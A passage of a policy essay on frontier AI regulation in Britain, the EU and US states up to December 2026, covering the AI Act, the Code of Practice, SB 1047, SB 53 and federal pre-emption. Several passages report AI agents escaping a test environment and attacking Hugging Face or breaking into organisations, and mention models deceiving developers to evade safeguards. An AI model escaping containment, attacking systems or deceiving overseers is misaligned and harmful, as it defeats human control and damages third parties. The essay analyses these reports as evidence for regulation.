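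Two weeks later Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that "we will legislate wherever necessary". He compared the safety institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little until there were inspectors to enforce them. This is a good argument for expertise, but the first four factory inspectors also had a law to enforce and a right to enter the mills, and the safety institute has no equivalent powers. Woollacott reported a similar complaint from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which said that Narayan's pledges contained no new power for the safety institute, no timetable and no duty on developers.

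The government then tried a less conspicuous route, adding a clause in mid-October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in its last stages in Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article, says ministers could use the clause to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, and warned that companies might keep their models out of Britain. She cited research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

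At the start of December 2026, Britain's options looked like this:

| Proposal | Who was behind it | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto promise of 2024 | Labour | Binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models | No bill introduced |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Sobel and ControlAI | Ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors | Introduced without government support |
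| General AI bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | One regulator, with duties that increase with risk | Recommendation |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Commons business committee | A regulator able to pause training and block releases | Recommendation |
| Clause in the cyber bill | The government | Inspect and test AI that critical services rely on | Tabled in October; the government still had to pass the bill |

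There was a private member's bill on superintelligence but no government bill on frontier AI. The cyber clause could give ministers real power over developers, but it is meant to protect essential services from attack, and a company could train a dangerous model that none of those services use.

### Burnham's tipping point

Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point". Four months earlier, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). He admitted to the MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

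He gave them two reasons for alarm. The first was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took some services offline, but payments continued and there was no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data. As his second reason, Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) notes that he gave no breakdown of those reports, and investigators had not yet established who was responsible for the attack on the department.

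The other reason was a letter Burnham had received that weekend from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the AI Security Institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Burnham said that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

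Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, summarises the evidence in the letter. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors saw no fully autonomous development yet, but partial automation worried them too, because if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors these miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

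The letter also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and much of the letter's data came from the companies' own estimates. Even so, Burnham was repeating a warning from his own officials about loss of control, whereas Sunak had relied on a public statement by outside experts and called the danger unlikely. The institute had given a British prime minister something to act on that did not come from a company head or a campaigner, although it still relied on the companies for many of its figures.

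The attack on the department is evidence of people using AI to do harm, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will escape control. It may still have done more to get Burnham's attention. Tom Ough, whom The Week quotes, wrote that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". This fits Birkland's account of focusing events. The attack hit a department that millions of people depend on, at a time when officials at the institute already had an explanation and some proposals ready.

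10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Britain would lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and seek a "Manchester Compact" whose aims were human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The announcement included no frontier AI bill.

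Burnham hoped to agree the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The institute's directors thought AI research could speed up considerably during 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world needed to move faster than his timetable. In the meantime, the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models and managing their risks.

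## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act lets officials fine companies that train frontier models and demand information from them, whereas Britain built an institute to test such models but gave it no law to enforce. The Act's drafters first set out to protect job applicants, borrowers and suspects from bad software, and the provisions on catastrophic risk came later.

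In April 2021 the European Commission published a first draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI by its use. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, deciding who can borrow money and helping the police assess suspects. Companies selling software for these high-risk uses would have to test it, document it and make sure a person could oversee it. Most other AI would face light duties or none.

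The draft contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. A model that can write poems, summarise contracts and screen CVs has no single use, so it would have come under the high-risk rules only once someone turned it into a hiring tool. Loss of control had no obvious place in this scheme either, because a model copying itself onto another company's servers is not a use that anyone has chosen.

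### From every model to the largest ones

National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. They worked on rules for general-purpose AI in the Council of the EU during 2022 and agreed a common position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. Their text would have applied high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that could be used for a high-risk purpose, and left the Commission to decide how those duties would apply.

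The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and adopted its own version by 499 votes to 28. Developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt, would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If their models generated text or pictures, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The listed risks did not include extinction, and the duties would have applied to every foundation model, however weak.

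That autumn Spain, which chaired the Council, steered the talks towards tiered rules, with light duties for all models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, described early progress and then a reversal, as Germany, France and Italy opposed comprehensive rules under pressure from their own AI companies. The best known of these were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. According to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that their plan would impose no sanctions at first.

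The three governments argued that the danger comes from applications of AI rather than from the technology itself. The 2021 draft was based on the same idea. It makes sense for hiring or credit, because a biased tool harms the same applicants whichever model it runs on, but it makes less sense for a model that could help someone make a weapon. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be "a historic failure".

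After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it and have a policy on copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. The Act came into force in August 2024.

### The line at 10^25

The Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products that others build on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, defines advanced capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the best on record, so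 the definition changes as the most advanced models improve.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers added a shortcut. Under the provision set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

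where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. An invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and would fall under the stricter rules. One with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6.3 × 10^24 and would escape them, unless the Commission designated it anyway.

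The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. But as computing power gets cheaper, more models reach a fixed threshold. By July 2025, the experts drafting detailed guidance for the Commission, who had been writing for between 5 and 15 providers, expected hundreds of models to exceed the threshold within a few years.

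The provider of a model above the threshold must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act addresses loss of control mostly in Recital 110, one of the non-binding paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that make copies of themselves in the same sentence as weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. It does not mention extinction. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

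### Four risks that signatories must examine

The Act leaves open how a company should assess any of this. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, since a company may show that it complies with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

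The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that chapter, lists four risks that signatories must always examine. They must look for other systemic risks too, but there they have more discretion:

| Danger | Recital 110 of the Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Always examine |
| Loss of control | Listed | Always examine |
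| Large-scale cyberattacks | Listed | Always examine |
| Disinformation | Listed | Always examine manipulation of large populations or powerful people; consider other false content |
| Discrimination | Listed | Consider |
| Loss of privacy | Listed | Consider |

The Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which are familiar from Bostrom's work. Signatories must set tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. White House staff proposed milestones in 2016 without such a plan.

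The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that lack enough data for a full assessment, and signatories accept that they should consider trends. A speculative risk can therefore trigger duties before anyone has been hurt. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the promises made in Seoul, but it must now explain its decision to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

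Earlier drafts of the code listed discrimination among the risks that companies must always examine. After a draft of March 2025 made examining it optional, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that a code could not narrow what lawmakers had agreed. The drafters' legal reason was that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and small, old models can also discriminate. One could also argue that the high-risk rules already dealt with biased hiring and lending, though that argument became weaker when the EU postponed those rules.

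### How much the extinction warning had to do with it

EU governments had agreed their position more than three months before the first of the 2023 letters, so the letters cannot have started the EU's work on general-purpose models. But people worried about extinction were already involved. The Future of Life Institute was not yet widely known when it began lobbying in Brussels in 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems.

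Other groups supported it for different reasons. Small companies that build products on other people's models did not want to be responsible for flaws they could not see or fix, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argued that large developers should carry more of the burden. Authors, publishers and musicians wanted to know whose work was in the training data. Many members of Parliament cared most about fundamental rights. The final text gave each group something, including a documentation duty that helps the small companies and a copyright policy that helps authors. Both requirements apply even to models that nobody considers an existential threat.

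The upper tier of the rules is the strongest evidence that the extinction warning had influence. In April 2023, the members of Parliament who answered the pause letter found parts of it alarmist but promised rules to steer "very powerful" AI. Parliament had already voted, without singling out the most powerful models, when von der Leyen read out the extinction statement that September. Negotiators added the upper tier that autumn.

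The phrase "unintended issues of control" in recital 110 appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The recital's lines about models copying themselves and about harm to an entire city closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. The drafters credited "international approaches". Governments had written both texts after a year of public warnings about advanced AI, and EU negotiators copied from them within weeks.

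That shows where the list of dangers came from, but not why France and Germany accepted binding rules. The threshold probably helped persuade them. In December 2023, 10^25 operations was roughly the scale of GPT-4, and Europe's own developers were thought to be below it. A government could therefore vote for strict duties on catastrophic risk knowing that they would fall mainly on Californian companies. Without the extinction warning, the Act would very likely still have had a chapter on general-purpose models, and perhaps a stricter tier for large ones, but it would have been less likely to mention self-replication.

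### Which duties came first

The part of the Act that deals with catastrophe is now in force, but most of the part the Commission began with is not. The delay came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the rules, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due. The dates below come from the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* and, for the newest ban, from The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

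| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, emotion recognition at work and similar uses | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
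| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's rules on a speculative risk have moved ahead of its rules on some present harms, but not all. Its first bans took effect before any of its rules on frontier models. The Omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfakes. Breaking it can bring a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for a provider that breaks the rules on general-purpose models. On the day the ban began, the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps.

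Much of the remaining difference comes from how ready each set of rules was to be applied. The general-purpose rules concern a few companies and one regulator, and the experts had finished the Code by the summer of 2025. The high-risk duties concern a very large number of companies in 27 countries, and each country had to appoint authorities. The duties also depend on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had not delivered on time.

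Lobbying also mattered, but it does not explain the pattern by itself. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to both sets of duties. They got a delay only for the high-risk ones. If business pressure had been decisive, the duties on model providers should have been delayed too. A more cynical explanation also fits. The high-risk rules burden European banks and manufacturers, while the strictest model rules fall mostly on American companies.

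None of this supports the claim that talk of extinction drew effort away from present harms, since different people were writing the standards and the Code. Still, people turned down for jobs by an algorithm must now wait 16 months longer for the duties that should protect them, which were due in August 2026.

### An escape from the laboratory

Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission named loss of control among the dangers the rules address and noted recent public attention to AI acting outside human control.

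In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during tests.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, found the questions more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

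It is doubtful whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view of lawyers who think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

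The official's view has some support in the text. Under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, providers should report a serious incident that "the development or use of the model causes", and development includes testing. But recitals do not bind a court, and the exemption is in the Act itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, in which companies promise to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole life, so the Commission has a reason to expect answers even if the lawyers are right. The difficulty arises because the Commission built the Act in 2021 around products and their uses, and an escaped model is neither on sale nor in use.

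On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that she still lacked a full picture. She said officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

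Newspapers had been calling this an investigation since October, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was "also possible". The scientific panel met again on 23 November, but by early December the Commission had announced no fine and no formal case against either company.

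It may also have too few people to build one. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety in 2026. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 and cited Britain's institute as the example of how to hire them.

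## State laws in the United States, from California's SB 1047 on

Most of the companies subject to the EU's strictest rules for AI models are in California. On 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed those rules, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the same companies. Legislators, researchers and companies argued over it for nearly eight months. Much of the argument was about whether a law should address a catastrophe that had never happened.

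*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing for a hearing that June, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction" among the risks. The bill itself does not mention extinction. The legislators wrote in its findings only that "future development" in AI might have the potential to create new threats, such as weapons of mass destruction.

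### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, would become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

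Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime
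- other harms of comparable gravity

The third item is the closest the bill came to covering loss of control. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan setting out how the model would be tested and when it would be shut down. Before release, the developer would have to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. These would include a model doing things no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical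 harm.

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. Josh Hawley had favoured private lawsuits in 2023, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state ask a judge to stop an imminent threat.

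### Too speculative, or just a bad bill?

The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Most of the prominent opposition came over the summer.

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the most explicit argument that the danger was distant. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and other harms for which there was ample evidence. Andrew Ng told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Unlike in 2015, he gave no dates and objected only that the danger might not be real.

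Academics and students at several Californian universities signed a statement calling SB 1047's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to the business group CalChamber (2024). VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun argued that fears about the dangers of AI were premature and could harm open research.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was probably the most influential academic opponent of SB 1047, and she did not claim that the danger was remote. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She expected its shutdown requirement to devastate open-source development, on which universities depend, and called its cost threshold arbitrary. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

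Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her calling it "more harmful than helpful" to California's lead in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave the state.

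| Opponent | Too speculative | Bad for business or innovation | Bad for open models | A federal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academics' statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Ng | Yes | | Yes | |
| LeCun | Yes | | Yes | |
| Li | | Yes | Yes | |
| Pelosi | | Yes | | |
| OpenAI | | Yes | | Yes |

Only the first column is about how distant the danger is. A legislator who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still have voted against the bill for any of the other reasons.

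The objection about open models had two parts. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group that promotes open AI, pointed out that developers cannot shut down a model once others have downloaded it. The final text answered this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The part about liability was harder to answer. A developer had to take reasonable care that other people's cheap modifications of its model would not cause critical harm, and the developer of an open model cannot supervise those modifications. Lofgren allowed that the risks might justify such a precaution, but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. So this objection depends partly on the first column. If a model really could help someone make a pathogen, the inability to recall it is a good reason to take care before release.

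Lofgren also argued that researchers did not yet have standard tests to show whether a model could cause critical harm, so the bill would hold companies to guidance that did not exist. This argument is stronger than the one about hypothetical risks, since a legislator could accept the danger and still doubt that a company could comply. But the bill asked for reasonable care, which courts judge in other fields without perfect measurements.

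Wiener answered the charge of speculation by arguing that waiting had gone badly before. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen." He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but pointed out that it had not. He also noted that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

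Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both supported the bill. Nine days after Li's article, Bengio replied in the same magazine that the bill would protect both consumers and innovation (Bengio 2024, *Yoshua Bengio*). On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. VentureBeat reports that their examples of severe risks included wider access to biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Like the bill's drafters, the employees emphasised people misusing AI more than AI causing harm by itself.

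### What Newsom rejected

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, with 48 members in favour according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

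Newsom's objections would lead to quite different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more developers, which would not ease his worry about holding back innovation. His second objection resembles the one that France, Germany and Italy had raised in Brussels. But the developer of a general-purpose model has to build in safeguards before knowing what people will ask it to do.

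Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt. SB 1047 was more flexible than he implied, because a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost requirement, so the law still would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

Newsom wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action." He disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He therefore rejected both the strongest version of the argument that the risks were distant and OpenAI's argument about jurisdiction.

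Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He contrasted the bill with federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's letter. "Demonstrable" can mean that a risk has already hurt someone, or that tests can show that a system could hurt people. Lofgren used it mostly in the first sense. Newsom cannot have meant only that, because he had just refused to wait for a catastrophe, and before a catastrophe the only evidence is tests and trends. Researchers could therefore meet his demand, and the British institute's trends report of December 2025 is a fair example of what he asked for.

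The veto message does not show how much the evidence influenced him. Technology companies and senior members of his own party had asked for the veto, and he could have given the same reasons no matter what had persuaded him.

### From liability to disclosure

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of three leaders of the resulting working group, which published its final report in June 2025. In a statement reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, Wiener's office said the experts had emphasised growing evidence for severe risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control".

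The experts changed the dispute by asking legislators to treat simulations, tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that had already occurred. Because companies held much of the relevant information, the experts also recommended more disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Legislators who think catastrophe very unlikely and those who expect one can both vote for a disclosure law, since both would learn something from it. White House staff had reasoned similarly in 2016. But if a company's disclosures are alarming, legislators still need to pass another law to act on them.

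Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
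| Size of disaster | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with some redactions | Write, follow and publish, with some redactions |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty |
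| Independent audit | Every year | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Newsom had objected to a threshold based on size but later signed a law that has one. Evidently he could accept it with lighter duties attached. The effect on universities had been among Li's concerns, and the revenue requirement spares them most of the duties.

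SB 53 covers loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control. But its reporting rule is narrower than that definition. Developers must report loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their safeguards. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that attack would have fit more easily into SB 1047's definition.

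California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but the developer decides how demanding the plan is. The promises companies made in Seoul worked in much the same way, except that companies could not be fined for breaking them.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. As in California, the governor accepted that the law should address catastrophic risk but insisted on lighter requirements for developers. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California's usual 15 days.

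Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, one of the duties California dropped between its first bill and its second. Audits address a weakness of disclosure, where the company writes the account of its own conduct, but they need competent auditors whom the companies do not control. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both of September 2026, concern this need. SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the enrolment of auditors.

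In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill to require safety plans and incident reports and to give whistleblowers the right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters do not seem to have minded Fiefia's defiance, since he beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote.

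Colorado, by contrast, retreated from a law on present harms. Its AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination by software that helps make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on telling people when such software is in use. The privacy group EPIC objected that it removed important safety and testing requirements. As in the EU, lawmakers backed away from rules on biased decisions but kept rules on frontier models, which affect far fewer companies.

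The old argument that the danger is distant has not disappeared. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported in November 2026 that LeCun still considered the risk of an AI takeover overblown. Some sceptics also told TVW that talk of doomsday distracted from immediate harms. But by then the main threat to state laws came from people who thought that states should not regulate AI development at all.

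### The attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, Congress can pass a law that overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Even SB 1047 had a clause deferring to federal law. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to pre-empt state AI laws since 2025, mostly arguing that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules.

Republican lawmakers first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt in November, which also failed. In March 2026, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described a third plan, to attach the measure to a package of popular bills on children's online safety.

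President Trump had meanwhile tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. But an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but by May other parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

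The White House set out what it wanted from Congress on 20 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) lists the proposal's main subjects as children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, with no mention of catastrophic risk among them. States could still use general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". This would remove most of their power over frontier models while leaving much of their power over present harms.

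In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published Congress's most serious proposal, a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and impose federal requirements in return. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face penalties of $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. It would override California's law but keep much of its content and add the audits it lacked. Even so, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

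In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the central duties in the state frontier laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the ban with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were three days, for example, a state could keep a deadline of one day but not one of 15. The stricter law is harder to identify when the two differ in kind. A state might require one audit a year, published in full, while the federal law required two confidential ones.

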